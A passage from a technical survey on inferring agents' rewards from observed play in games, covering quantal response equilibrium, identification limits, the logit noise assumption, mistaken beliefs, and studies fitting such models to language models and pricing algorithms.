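times as much. After one round the second hunter's rate is about 1.8 points above the first's. After two rounds the first hunter's is about 3.4 points higher, and the estimates keep moving away from the truth although they started close to it. At the lowest QRE the factor is 0.43, so the same procedure removes the gap.

Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010) gave an example of such a failure, in which the repeated estimates settle on a wrong parameter value even with very large samples. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2012) showed that convergence depends on how strongly best responses magnify errors near the equilibrium, and proposed modified updates that converge in more cases. Hunters who learn from experience are unlikely to stay at the middle QRE, so the hunting example is less worrying. But an observer usually can't tell in advance whether the data come from an equilibrium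 where the method works. Comparing the repeated estimate with the original two-step estimate is an easy check.

### Estimators from machine learning

Another approach is to solve for a QRE at each candidate reward and compare it with the data. This uses the full model, but the result depends on which QRE the solver finds. Suppose the hunters play the lowest QRE, and the observer tests the true payoffs with a solver that starts from even odds. The solver finds the highest QRE, where each hunter chooses hare with probability 6 in a million. The average log-likelihood of a hunter's choice is then −11.7, compared with −0.13 at the QRE they are playing. The observer would reject the true rewards because the solver found the wrong equilibrium.

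One response is to consider only games with a unique equilibrium. *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games* (Shenghui Chen, Yue Yu and colleagues, 2023) does this for games in which each player's reward is a constant plus a weighted sum of terms that describe the players' behaviour. The paper gives conditions under which players who choose soft best responses have a unique equilibrium. Its inverse method computes the equilibrium for the current parameters, adjusts the parameters to bring it closer to observed play, and moves them back into the allowed set if they have left it. In a predator–prey simulation, the recovered parameters reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed policies at least a hundredfold relative to a baseline. This measures how well the method reproduces behaviour, and very different rewards can reproduce the same behaviour equally well.

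*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) instead changes the definition of equilibrium. In its model, agents revise their actions one at a time, and each makes a soft best response to the actions the others have just chosen. Repeating this many times produces a fixed distribution over joint actions. In a one-shot game this distribution is unique, because any joint action can eventually follow any other. The paper's objective multiplies together the probabilities of each agent's action given the others' actions, which avoids calculating the joint distribution. A classifier then learns to distinguish the observed behaviour from that of simulated agents, and the method recovers the rewards from the classifier. According to *DIML*, adversarial methods of this kind scale to high-dimensional problems.

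This equilibrium differs from a QRE, which affects the estimated rewards. In the stag hunt at τ = 1, each hunter would hunt stag 85% of the time in Yu and colleagues' model, with a correlation of 0.68 between their choices. In the QRE, each would hunt stag 94% of the time, and their choices would be uncorrelated.

Suppose the data come from the QRE and the observer fits an unrestricted reward with Yu and colleagues' objective. Because the hunters choose independently, the first hunts stag 94% of the time whatever the second does. The fitted reward therefore makes stag worth 2.76 more than hare whichever the second hunts, which would mean that the hunters don't care about coordinating. This is one of the false rewards that fit a single QRE, and the method selects it from the whole feasible set.

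Pooling data from the lowest and highest QREs at τ = 0.25 causes the opposite mistake. The hunters' actions are now strongly correlated, and the same objective gives stag an advantage of 0.90 against stag and −0.89 against hare. The observer correctly identifies a stag hunt but underestimates stag's advantage against stag by more than two-thirds. The objective uses the correlation as evidence about rewards, whereas a two-step method would treat it as a warning.

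A later method by Fu and colleagues solves one single-agent problem per agent. It needs only the others' observed policies, so it works at any equilibrium. According to *DIML*, Wu and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption that agents know each other's goals from the start. *DIML* itself uses the whole path of agents' behaviour while they are learning to estimate the common rule that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, such as the rules of an auction, rather than each agent's private reward.

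### Why rare actions dominate the error

Even with data from one known equilibrium, the observer has only estimates of the policies and the transition law. Freihaut and Ramponi work out how errors in these affect the recovered rewards in general two-player games. Write hats for estimated quantities and R_max for the largest possible reward. Their Theorem 3.7 bounds the error in player 1's reward for the joint action (a,b) in state s by

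[ τ_1 |log π_1(a|s) − log π̂_1(a|s)| + γ D + R_max Σ |π_2(b'|s) − π̂_2(b'|s)| ] / [ π_2(b|s) π̂_2(b|s) ],

where D is the largest error in the expected value of the next state, over player 2's actions, that comes from misestimating the transition law.

Rare actions increase the estimation error in two ways. If player 1 rarely chooses a, a small error in its estimated frequency causes a large error in the logarithm of that frequency. The division also magnifies every error in the numerator when player 2 rarely chooses b. For example, if player 2 plays b 1% of the time, the bound multiplies the numerator by about 10,000.

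This is more than necessary. Suppose we build the true and estimated rewards from the same V_1 and the same rewards against player 2's other actions. The formula for the feasible set then gives a bound that divides by π̂_2(b|s) only once, so the factor is 100. However, this bound also contains a term that the theorem leaves out, because an error in player 2's policy changes the distribution of the next state as well as player 1's expected current reward. The extra term can be as large as γ max|V_1| times the total error in player 2's policy, and it matters most when γ is close to 1.

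To see how much data this requires, suppose that the observer knows everything except how often player 1 chooses a in state s. With N visits to the state, the standard error of the logarithm of this frequency is about √[(1 − π_1(a|s))/(N π_1(a|s))]. Dividing by π_2(b|s) gives the error in the reward. At τ_1 = 1, a standard error of 0.1 takes this many visits:

| How often player 1 chooses a | How often player 2 chooses b | Visits needed |
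|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 400 |
| 1% | 50% | 39,600 |
| 50% | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 99,000,000 |

Player 2's rare actions require more visits than the agent's own rare actions, because the number of visits needed for an action b of player 2 grows with the square of 1/π_2(b|s). The observer could reduce this number by arranging for player 2 to choose b more often, as in the experiments with different partners.

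Freihaut and Ramponi turn their error bound into a guarantee for the whole feasible set. Let the players have m and n actions, and let Δ be the probability of the rarest action in any state. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their method needs

γ² R_max² |S| m n / [ (1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴ ]

samples. Here ε limits how much a player could gain, in the true regularized game, by deviating from an equilibrium of the recovered one. For the shared corridor with ε = 0.1, this is about 600 million. Halving Δ multiplies the number by 16, mostly because the error bound divides by the other player's probability twice. With more players, the product mn becomes the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially.

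The guarantee holds even if the game has several QREs, because every QRE of a game with nearly correct rewards and transitions is nearly a QRE of the true game. But it ensures only that every reward in the true feasible set is close to some reward in the estimated set, and vice versa. An observer who picks one reward from the estimated set could still pick one far from the true reward.

It also assumes a generative model, meaning a simulator that the observer can start in any state with any joint action. If two agents each choose an action with probability 1%, an observer who only watches would see those actions together on average once in 10,000 visits to the state, and would learn little about where they lead. Freihaut and Ramponi leave learning from observation alone to future work.

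When the rewards depend on a few parameters, using the data more efficiently can reduce the error caused by rare actions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* points out that the error guarantees for least squares on log-ratios depend on the inverse of the rarest action's probability. In the worst case, this inverse is of order |B|e^(2ηS), where |B| is the number of actions, η is the inverse temperature and S is the limit on the length of the weight vector. With two actions and ηS = 3, it is about 800. Maximum likelihood avoids much of this problem because it gives little weight to log-ratios that are estimated imprecisely.

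For example, suppose an agent chooses three actions 60%, 39% and 1% of the time. An unknown θ raises the values of the second and third actions equally, and these values are otherwise known. The log-ratio of either action's frequency to the first action's gives an estimate of θ. Averaging the two estimates requires about 6.6 times as many observations as maximum likelihood, because it gives half the weight to an estimate that depends on an action chosen only 1% of the time. Maximum likelihood can't help if the rare action's reward has its own parameter, since only the rare choices then provide information about it.

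Combining data from several equilibria, partners or markets helps little if the policies in them are similar. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) calculates how much more data is needed when they are. Here η measures how far the rivals' policies differ across the data. If part of a firm's reward depends on d rivals jointly, the strength of the evidence about that part is at most proportional to η^d, and the sample has to grow in proportion to 1/η^(2d).

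The exponent arises because rivals choose independently. If two rivals enter with probabilities q_1 and q_2, both enter with probability q_1q_2. To separate the effect of having both in the market from the effects of each alone, the observer needs both probabilities to change, and the informative part is the product of the two changes. When policy differences are ten times smaller, the observer needs 100 times as much data to learn the effect of one rival and 10,000 times as much to learn the joint effect of two. Observing more transition laws doesn't help, because they don't change how much the rivals' policies vary.

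Liu and Lin apply this to American Airlines and Southwest on 241 routes where both appear. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 combinations of route and quarter, so the data contain few examples of how American behaves without it. On their main grid of states, the equations had rank 42 of 48, so some effects of Southwest's presence were identified but others were not. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest's presence on American's payoff had an interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while the observed behaviour covered a range of 8.9. Narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information.

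## What the logit assumption contributes

All these methods turn choice frequencies into differences in value by taking logarithms, which is correct only if the noise in agents' choices has the logit form. With two actions, an agent picks the first when its advantage in value exceeds the difference between the two random shocks. The advantage an observer infers therefore depends on how that difference is distributed. Here are the results for three distributions with the same standard deviation, 1.81, which is the logit value at τ = 1:

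| How often the agent picks the better action | Advantage if the difference is logistic (logit) | Advantage if it is normal | Advantage if it is uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.53 | 1.88 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.22 | 3.08 |
| All but one time in a million | 13.8 | 8.6 | 3.1 |

For actions that the agent takes moderately often, assuming normal noise gives an inferred reward about a tenth higher than assuming logit noise. For an action that the agent almost never takes, the inferred reward depends mostly on the assumed tail of the noise distribution, and no realistic amount of data would correct a wrong assumption about that tail.

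Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler showed that replacing the logit with another known shock distribution doesn't change how many reward parameters we can identify from behaviour. Identification is much weaker when the distribution is unknown.

### Shocks that can explain any behaviour

Haile and colleagues prove that if the observer can choose the shocks' distribution freely, QRE can fit any behaviour in any one-shot game, as long as every action has positive probability. This remains true if the shocks must have mean zero and be independent across actions, or if every action's shock must have the same distribution.

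*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) illustrates the result with an agent who chooses between actions worth 1 and 2 and takes the worse one 90% of the time. Independent shocks can explain this if the better action gets no shock and the worse one gets a shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The average shock is zero, and the worse action comes out ahead 90% of the time. Identically distributed shocks can also explain it if the better action's shock is uniform between −10 and 10 and the worse action's shock is always 2 higher, except that values above 10 wrap round to the bottom of the range. The worse action's shock is then also uniform, and it exceeds the other shock by 2 in 90% of cases.

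In a game, the other players' observed play determines each player's expected payoffs, so the same construction works for one player at a time. It works for any payoffs, so observed play can't rule any out, and the feasible reward set contains every reward. Haile and colleagues point out that this is worse than failing to identify unique payoffs, because the data contain no information about them.

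Assuming logit shocks usually restricts the predicted behaviour a lot, but not in every game. Haile and colleagues discuss a three-action game from McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper. Once the noise is moderately low, logit QREs give one action a probability close to zero and can divide the rest between the other two in almost any way, as long as the Nash action gets at least half. A good fit in that game is therefore weak evidence for the logit assumption.

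### Ranking actions without the logit

Goeree and colleagues reply by restricting how players respond to payoffs rather than the shocks themselves. Their regular QRE requires four things:

- Every action has some probability.
- Choice probabilities vary smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Raising one action's expected payoff makes that action more likely.
- Actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones.

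Shocks satisfy the last condition if they are interchangeable, meaning that relabelling the actions doesn't change the shocks' joint distribution. Independent, identically distributed shocks, such as the logit's, are interchangeable.

In one version of matching pennies, these conditions rule out five-sixths of all possible pairs of choice probabilities. The row player earns 9 if the players choose up and left, 1 if they choose down and right, and −1 otherwise. The column player earns −1 whenever the row player earns a positive amount, and 1 otherwise. In a regular QRE, the row player must choose up at least half the time, and the column player must choose left between a sixth and half of the time. Logit QREs can produce every pair inside these limits if each player has their own temperature, so the logit form excludes nothing more in this game.

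For an observer who doesn't know the payoffs, the ranking condition replaces each log-ratio equation with an inequality. Suppose a hunter hunts stag 94% of the time with a partner who also hunts stag 94% of the time, and 27% of the time with a partner who never does. The hunter usually hunts hare with the second partner, so hare is the better reply to hare. Stag must then be the better reply to stag, since otherwise the hunter would not favour stag with the first partner. The observer can therefore identify the stag hunt without the logit assumption, but learns nothing about the size of the payoffs. *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, builds an equilibrium concept on this ranking condition.

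The ranking condition can fail if some actions have noisier payoffs than others. Goeree and colleagues give an example with three actions worth 1, 2 and 3, whose shocks are normal with variances of 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The agent takes the worst action 26% of the time and the middle one almost never. (They say the agent takes the worst action about half the time, which would require a much larger variance.) An observer who ranked the actions by frequency would put the worst action above the middle one. Goeree and colleagues know of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

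They also question whether noise should be additive, since an error of 25 cents is more likely in a decision about hundreds of dollars than in one about pennies. If payoffs are positive, an alternative is to make the probability of an action proportional to its expected payoff raised to the power 1/μ, where μ measures the noise. They cite experiments by Laury and Holt in which this rule fitted the data better when stakes ranged from a few dollars to several hundred.

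If choice probabilities depended on the ratios of an agent's Q-values in a state instead of their differences, the observer could detect potential shaping, which preserves the differences but not the ratios. The observer would still lack one number per state, because multiplying all the Q-values in a state by the same positive number wouldn't affect the agent's choices. So the number of choice probabilities determines how much is ambiguous, while additive noise, as in the logit model, makes the missing number an added constant rather than a scale factor.

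### Testing QRE across games

A researcher can test QRE without assuming the logit by observing the same people in several games and assuming that the distribution of their shocks stays the same. Haile and colleagues call this assumption invariance. One of their proposed tests ranks a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs rise from the first game to the second, with the largest rise first. If QRE and invariance hold, then for every k, the total probability of the top k actions must be at least as high in the second game as in the first.

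Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a statistical test of this kind for any number of games. Let φ(u) be the average perturbed payoff of a player who faces expected payoffs u and takes the action with the highest perturbed payoff. This function is convex, and its slope with respect to an action's expected payoff is the probability of that action. If the expected payoffs are u and u' in two games, and the choice probabilities are π and π', convexity gives

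φ(u') ≥ φ(u) + Σ π(a)[u'(a) − u(a)].

Swapping the games gives a second inequality, and adding the two leaves

Σ [π'(a) − π(a)][u'(a) − u(a)] ≥ 0.

On average, players must shift towards actions whose expected payoffs have risen relative to the others. Adding the inequalities around a cycle of three or more games gives further conditions, and all these conditions together are called cyclic monotonicity.

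Melo and colleagues recruited 96 students to play four card-matching games with three cards per player. The games differed only in the row player's payoffs. Each student played both roles and met a new random opponent each round. The four games give 20 cycles, so there are 40 inequalities across the two roles.

The pooled data rejected QRE clearly, with a test statistic of 68.2 against a 5% critical value of 30.0. All the violations came from the row players. The published choice frequencies for two of the games show what went wrong:

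| Row player's card | Expected payoff in game 3 | How often players chose it | Expected payoff in game 4 | How often players chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 34% | 17.8 | 47% |
| 2 | 20.0 | 46% | 19.7 | 22% |
| Joker | 18.4 | 20% | 17.3 | 31% |

From game 3 to game 4, card 1's expected payoff fell the most, yet players chose it more often. Card 2's fell the least, yet players chose it less than half as often as in game 3. The inequality requires the sum to be at least zero, but it is −0.39. In game 4, card 2 had the highest expected payoff but was chosen least often, so an observer who didn't know the payoffs would have inferred that it was the worst card.

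Pooling treats all the students as if their shocks had the same distribution. Melo and colleagues also tested each student separately, assuming that students expected their opponents to play as they themselves did in the other role. These tests rejected QRE for only 29 of the 96 students at the 5% level, and allowing for risk aversion made little difference. But each student made only 40 choices, whereas the simulations of the test's power used at least 1,000 observations. Failing to reject QRE for the other 67 students is therefore weak evidence that they followed it.

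Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, used play across games to identify the players' utility and the distribution of their noise. They strongly rejected the logit, but with a flexible noise distribution they couldn't reject quantal response for 70% of participants. For people, noisy best response therefore has more support than the logit formula that turns choice frequencies into rewards.

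The invariance of the noise distribution across games is also doubtful. Haile and colleagues cite studies in which a single distribution predicted behaviour poorly across games, and suggest that noise may grow with the stakes. If it does, an observer who has recovered the rewards correctly will still mispredict behaviour in a game with much higher stakes unless they also adjust the temperature.

### Shocks, entropy payments and mistakes

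Even if the logit formula is right, the observer has to decide whether the agent counts its own randomness as a gain. This decision doesn't affect the rewards inferred from a one-shot game, but it does affect those inferred from a Markov game, because the current choices of an agent that looks ahead depend on whether it values its future randomness.

If the noise comes from private payoff shocks, an agent tends to pick an action when that action's shock is high, so the shock it receives is positive on average even though the shocks have mean zero. With logit shocks, the average gain is exactly τ_i H(π_i(·|s)), which is why private shocks and entropy bonuses give the same values as well as the same choices. Melo and colleagues show that other shock distributions also have an equivalent bonus for randomness, with a different convex function in place of negative entropy.

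Now suppose that the noise consists of mistakes. In the 1998 extension of QRE to games with several moves, McKelvey and Palfrey treat each decision point as if a separate agent made the choice. Each agent anticipates mistakes at later decision points, but it cares only about the original game's payoffs and its own shock, so later shocks add nothing to the value of an action.

For example, an agent chooses between a room with one button and a room with ten. It presses one button at the next step, no button gives any reward, and the task then ends. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, an agent rewarded for entropy picks the second room 89% of the time, because choosing among ten buttons is worth log 10 ≈ 2.3 to it. An agent that is random only because it makes mistakes picks each room half the time. An observer who sees the 89% and assumes the agent is making mistakes will conclude that the buttons in the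 second room give 2.3 more reward than the button in the first.

In the zero-sum form from *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, each player also pays for its opponent's entropy.

To compare the rewards that these models recover from the same play, let both players have temperature τ and write j for agent i's opponent. All three models use the same soft best response, so the policy gives

Q_i(s,a_i) = τ log π_i(a_i|s) + W(s)

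for some function W that behaviour doesn't reveal. Averaging Q_i over the agent's own actions gives W(s) − τH(π_i(·|s)). This is the value of the state if the noise consists of mistakes. Adding the agent's entropy bonus gives W(s), its value under shocks or entropy payments. In the zero-sum form, the value is W(s) − τH(π_j(·|s)).

In each model, the averaged reward is Q_i(s,a_i) minus the discounted expected value of the next state. With the same Q_i, this gives

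r̄_i(mistakes) = r̄_i(shocks) + γτE[H(π_i(·|s'))|s,a_i]

r̄_i(zero-sum form) = r̄_i(shocks) + γτE[H(π_j(·|s'))|s,a_i].

The extra terms vanish when γ = 0. If the relevant entropy is the same in every state, they only add a constant. Otherwise they can make an action look more or less rewarding depending on how unpredictable play is in the states it leads to. For an agent with two actions, the extra term in the mistakes model is at most γτ log 2, or about 0.62 at γ = 0.9 and τ = 1.

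The two-firm entry game shows how much this can matter. Take the observed entry frequencies from before, again with γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, and set the reward for staying out to zero. The game isn't zero-sum, so the last row only illustrates the effect of charging a firm for its rival's entropy:

| Meaning of the noise | Monopoly profit | Duopoly profit | Entry cost | Entry rate if a regulator bans the rival |
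|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks or entropy payments | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 86% |
| Mistakes | 1.66 | −1.02 | 1.00 | 84% |
| Own entropy paid, rival's entropy charged | 2.09 | −0.62 | 1.00 | 87% |

All three sets of payoffs fit the firms' behaviour exactly. A monopolist almost always stays in the market, so its next choice has little entropy. An observer who counts entropy as a gain must therefore infer a higher monopoly profit to explain why firms want that position. The entry cost is the same in every row because it depends on comparing firms that differ only in what they did last year. The predictions after a ban are also close, partly because the different profits in each model are offset by a different value of future randomness. Combining one model's profits with another's value function would remove this offset.

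Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler remark that interpreting the shocks as mistakes conflicts with forward-looking behaviour. The usual value function adds the shock on each chosen action to the agent's future payoff, so if the shocks were mistakes, the agent would count its own future errors as part of its payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey remove this inconsistency by leaving the shocks out of the value function, but their approach still assumes that the agent can predict exactly how often it will make each mistake and yet can't avoid making it.

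Under the mistakes model, Haile and colleagues' theorem also extends to Markov games. Given any rewards, the observed policies determine every Q-value, regardless of the shocks. If each state can have its own shock distribution, we can then choose distributions that produce the observed choice probabilities. Without restrictions on the noise, we therefore could not learn anything about the rewards from observing one equilibrium of a Markov game.

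### When agents misjudge each other

QRE also assumes that agents know how often the others take each action. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer relax this assumption with a model in which players underestimate how strongly others respond to payoffs. They found experimental evidence of such beliefs in some games.

Wrong beliefs distort the recovered rewards because the observer averages over what the others actually do, while the agent averages over what it expects them to do. Suppose the stag hunter, for whom stag is worth 3 more than hare against stag and 1 less against hare, thinks every partner is closer to a coin toss than they really are. When a partner hunts stag 94% of the time, the hunter expects 72%, halfway between the truth and 50%. When a partner hunts stag half the time, the hunter is right. At τ = 1, the hunter's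 log-odds of stag are 1.88 with the first partner and 1 with the second. An observer who assumes correct beliefs solves

0.94x + 0.06y = 1.88

0.50x + 0.50y = 1.00

and gets x = 2 and y = 0. The hunter's true concern for coordination, x − y, is 4, but the observer estimates 2 and can no longer tell that hare is the better reply to hare.

Without any restriction on beliefs, each new partner adds one equation and one new unknown, the hunter's belief about that partner, so there are always more unknowns than equations. But if the observer knows that the hunter has correct beliefs about two partners who behave differently, their two equations determine x and y. The observer can then work out the hunter's beliefs about every other partner. For example, if the hunter hunts stag 38% of the time with a partner who never does, the log-odds are −0.49, so the hunter must expect that partner to hunt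 stag about (−0.49 + 1)/4 ≈ 13% of the time.

A third partner also allows a test of beliefs when the payoffs are unknown. Let ℓ_1, ℓ_2 and ℓ_3 be the hunter's log-odds with three partners, and q_1, q_2 and q_3 the hunter's beliefs about how often they hunt stag. Each ℓ equals y + q(x − y), so

(ℓ_1 − ℓ_2)/(ℓ_1 − ℓ_3) = (q_1 − q_2)/(q_1 − q_3).

If the beliefs are correct, the ratio on the left must match the one calculated from the partners' actual frequencies. A mismatch shows that the hunter is wrong about at least one partner, provided the model is otherwise right. But a hunter whose beliefs all lie halfway between the actual frequencies and 50% would pass this test with any number of partners, because halving all the differences leaves their ratios unchanged.

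Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) study identification in dynamic games without assuming that players' beliefs are correct. This is harder than in static games because a firm that is wrong about its rival will also be wrong about which state comes next, so its mistake affects both its expected current profit and the value it places on the future.

Another way to learn agents' beliefs is to ask them what they expect. Melo and colleagues did this in some rounds, before showing students the outcome. Using these stated beliefs, they tested the row and column roles separately and rejected QRE at the 5% level for 5 of 59 students as row players and 10 of 61 as column players. When they used the opponents' actual choices instead, they rejected it for 7 and 16 of 96 students, respectively. These proportions are almost the same, so replacing actual frequencies with stated beliefs made little difference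 in this experiment, though the students had no financial incentive to report their beliefs accurately.

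## Inferring the goals of interacting AI agents

People follow the logit formula only roughly. Some AI agents might follow it more closely, because their developers put an entropy bonus in the training objective. But AI agents' choices vary for other reasons too, and most of these change what an observer should infer.

### Where an AI agent's randomness comes from

Algorithms trained with an entropy bonus come closest to the theory, but they don't match it exactly. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, sets prices with one such algorithm, soft actor-critic. The algorithm keeps adjusting its temperature to hold its entropy near a target, so the temperature depends on both the market and the agent. It draws prices from a normal distribution, which is a soft best response only if Q falls quadratically from its peak. A firm can also switch off the noise once training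 ends, as Frick does to test the trained algorithms. An observer would then have only the inequalities that perfect play implies.

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If the answer is a single token, this divides the log-odds between two actions by T. With the same reward, a model that chooses one of the two actions 80% of the time at T = 1 will choose it 94% of the time at T = 0.5. An observer who doesn't know T therefore can't recover the reward's scale. Sampling noise that a user adds after training also acts like a mistake, because training never rewarded the model for it.

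If a model reasons before it answers, T affects every token of the reasoning and this formula no longer applies. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on versions of matching pennies that raise one player's prize for matching on a particular action. Gemma 4, with reasoning on and T = 1, played that player in the raised-prize games and gave the same answer in all 40 replies for 65 of the 72 prompts. Without reasoning, it sometimes chose based on the order of the options. In one version, it chose the action listed first in all 480 replies, although one action would have earned $100 more on average against an opponent who chose evenly. Each action was listed first in half the prompts, so Gemma 4 chose each one 50% of the time, and an observer who saw only that rate would infer that the two actions were worth the same.

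Models can also randomize on purpose. When Foster let them request random numbers, Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in nearly every game decision. Its choice frequencies were within 2.2 percentage points of Nash equilibrium on average, about as close as exact equilibrium play would come. Applying the log formula to this kind of randomness gives the wrong values. In the game with the largest prize, the second player's Nash strategy is to choose left one time in eight, even though left and right earn the same against the first player's Nash strategy. According to the formula with τ = 1, right would be worth log 7 ≈ 1.95 more than left.

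### When the reference policy is unknown

Developers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning often penalize departures from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model's own policy before fine-tuning. Suppose the penalty is τ_i times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_ref. In each state, the agent chooses probabilities m(a_i) to maximize

Σ m(a_i) Q_i(s,a_i) − τ_i Σ m(a_i) log[ m(a_i)/π_ref(a_i|s) ].

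Setting the derivatives equal, as for the entropy bonus, gives

π_i(a_i|s) = π_ref(a_i|s) exp(Q_i(s,a_i)/τ_i) / Σ_b π_ref(b|s) exp(Q_i(s,b)/τ_i).

The value V_i(s) is τ_i times the logarithm of the denominator. Taking logarithms and averaging over the other agents as before gives

r̄_i(s,a_i) = τ_i log[ π_i(a_i|s)/π_ref(a_i|s) ] + V_i(s) − γE[V_i(s')|s,a_i].

For language models, the penalty applies to whole replies. If only the action in a reply affects the reward and what happens next, summing the probabilities of all replies that contain the same action gives the same formula. When π_ref is uniform and every state has the same number of actions, the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus up to a constant.

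An observer who wrongly assumes a uniform reference policy adds τ_i log π_ref to the reward. For a robot that goes 80% of the time at τ = 1, the correct inference depends on the reference policy:

| How often the reference policy goes | How much more going is worth than waiting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 95% | −1.56 |

If π_ref is unknown, every reward fits. To see this, pick any averaged reward and solve

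V_i(s) = −τ_i log Σ π_i(a_i|s) exp( −[ r̄_i(s,a_i) + γE[V_i(s')|s,a_i] ]/τ_i ).

The right-hand side is a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution. With that solution, the reference policy π_i exp((V_i − Q_i)/τ_i) sums to one and makes the observed play an equilibrium. Normalizing the rewards by setting one action's reward to zero does not identify them. Each state still has |A_i| − 1 unknown averaged rewards, and the reference policy adds another |A_i| − 1 unknowns, but behaviour supplies only |A_i| − 1 equations.

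Observing an agent with new partners only partly identifies its rewards. Suppose a stag hunter hunts stag 94% of the time when its partner also does so 94% of the time, and 73% of the time when its partner hunts stag half the time. If the hunter's reference policy is uniform, this behaviour implies that stag is worth 3 more than hare when the partner hunts stag and 1 less when the partner hunts hare. If the reference policy gives stag a 12% probability, the same behaviour implies that stag is worth 5 more than hare when the partner hunts stag and 1 more when the partner hunts hare. The two advantages differ by 4 in both cases, but an observer who doesn't know the reference policy can't tell whether hare is ever the better reply.

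The obvious remedy is to run the reference model in the same situations. Its developer can do this, and so can anyone else if the weights are public. These results are derivations, and the studies below don't test them on AI agents.

### Fitting QRE to language models

Several studies have fitted QRE or related models to language models' choices. In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used truncated QRE, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason, and those who reason further ahead choose less noisily. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) fitted logit response models to choices in a bluffing game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) compared logit QRE with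 a new model that allows players' choices to be correlated. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) fitted a model of limited reasoning depth and a model in which the player makes a soft best response to an opponent who chooses each action with equal probability.

| Study | Models | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 22 | 13 games, 30 runs each | For OpenAI's o1, the average reasoning depth ranged from 0.07 to 4.74 across games |
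| Pechon-Elkins and Chun | 7 | 400 bluffing games and 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas | A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as QRE |
| Zhao and colleagues | 6 | 12 two-action games, 201,600 decisions | QRE fitted AI play much worse than human play |
| Ferraz and colleagues | 4 | All 144 two-action games with strictly ranked payoffs | Three models resembled players who reason one step ahead, and the fourth reasoned about two |

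All four studies fix the model's payoffs in advance and estimate its noise or reasoning depth, so they don't test whether an observer could recover an unknown reward.

Zhao and colleagues give the clearest measure of fit. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the best-fitting logit QRE from observed play was 0.243 for pairs of AI models and 0.009 for people. A divergence of 0.243 means that a typical pair of choices is about 28% more probable under the observed frequencies than under QRE. Sampling noise would account for only about 0.008 of it, since each pair of models supplied 200 joint choices. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the people played 200 rounds and could learn, while the AI models made one-shot decisions without feedback. The new model reduced the divergence for AI play only to 0.235, even though it has four adjustable parameters to fit the three independent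 frequencies in a two-action game.

The bluffing study is weaker evidence against QRE. Its fits used a fixed rule for updating beliefs and a payoff formula that differed from the actual game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also corrected their first results because a limit on reply length had left many answers empty, and their software had silently replaced these with fixed moves. After the correction, they could estimate λ in the bluffing game for only five of the seven models.

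Foster did not fit a QRE, but his results allow a rough check. When the first player's largest prize is eight times the base prize, the first player chooses the high-prize action at most about 85% of the time in any logit QRE with the same temperature for both players. All six models chose it at least 95% of the time when they reasoned, and 96% of people chose it in an earlier experiment.

Different temperatures for the two roles could explain a higher rate, but not the behaviour of Gemini 3.8 Flash. As the second player, it almost always chose right, which makes the high-prize action worse for the first player, yet it chose that action when it played first. If two copies played each other, an observer who assumed correct beliefs would infer that the first player preferred the action that earned it half as much.

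The method of changing partners would also fail if the agent's beliefs never changed. A stag hunter who expects every partner to choose stag and hare equally often hunts stag 73% of the time at τ = 1, whoever the partner is. The observer would conclude that stag is always worth 1 more than hare and that the hunter doesn't care about coordinating.

### Whether pricing algorithms reach an equilibrium

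Pricing algorithms should be a good test case, because the programmer usually sets the reward. In most studies, researchers check whether prices end up near the single-period Nash equilibrium or the monopoly price, so they don't test QRE directly.

Many standard algorithms approach Nash equilibrium. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After 10 million periods, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB, an algorithm that tries options whose payoffs are still uncertain, and in 5 of the 7 pairings with it. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum. Pairings in which neither algorithm used the rival's prices took a median of 600,000 periods to become competitive, so an observer could easily mistake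 unfinished learning for a preference for high prices.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) likewise found lasting high prices only when a few sellers all used UCB or all used Q-learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews a result showing that Q-learning can also become competitive if it explores enough. Q-learning typically explores by picking a price at random a fixed share of the time. All prices except the one currently estimated to be best are then equally likely, so the log formula would assign them equal value, however much their profits differ.

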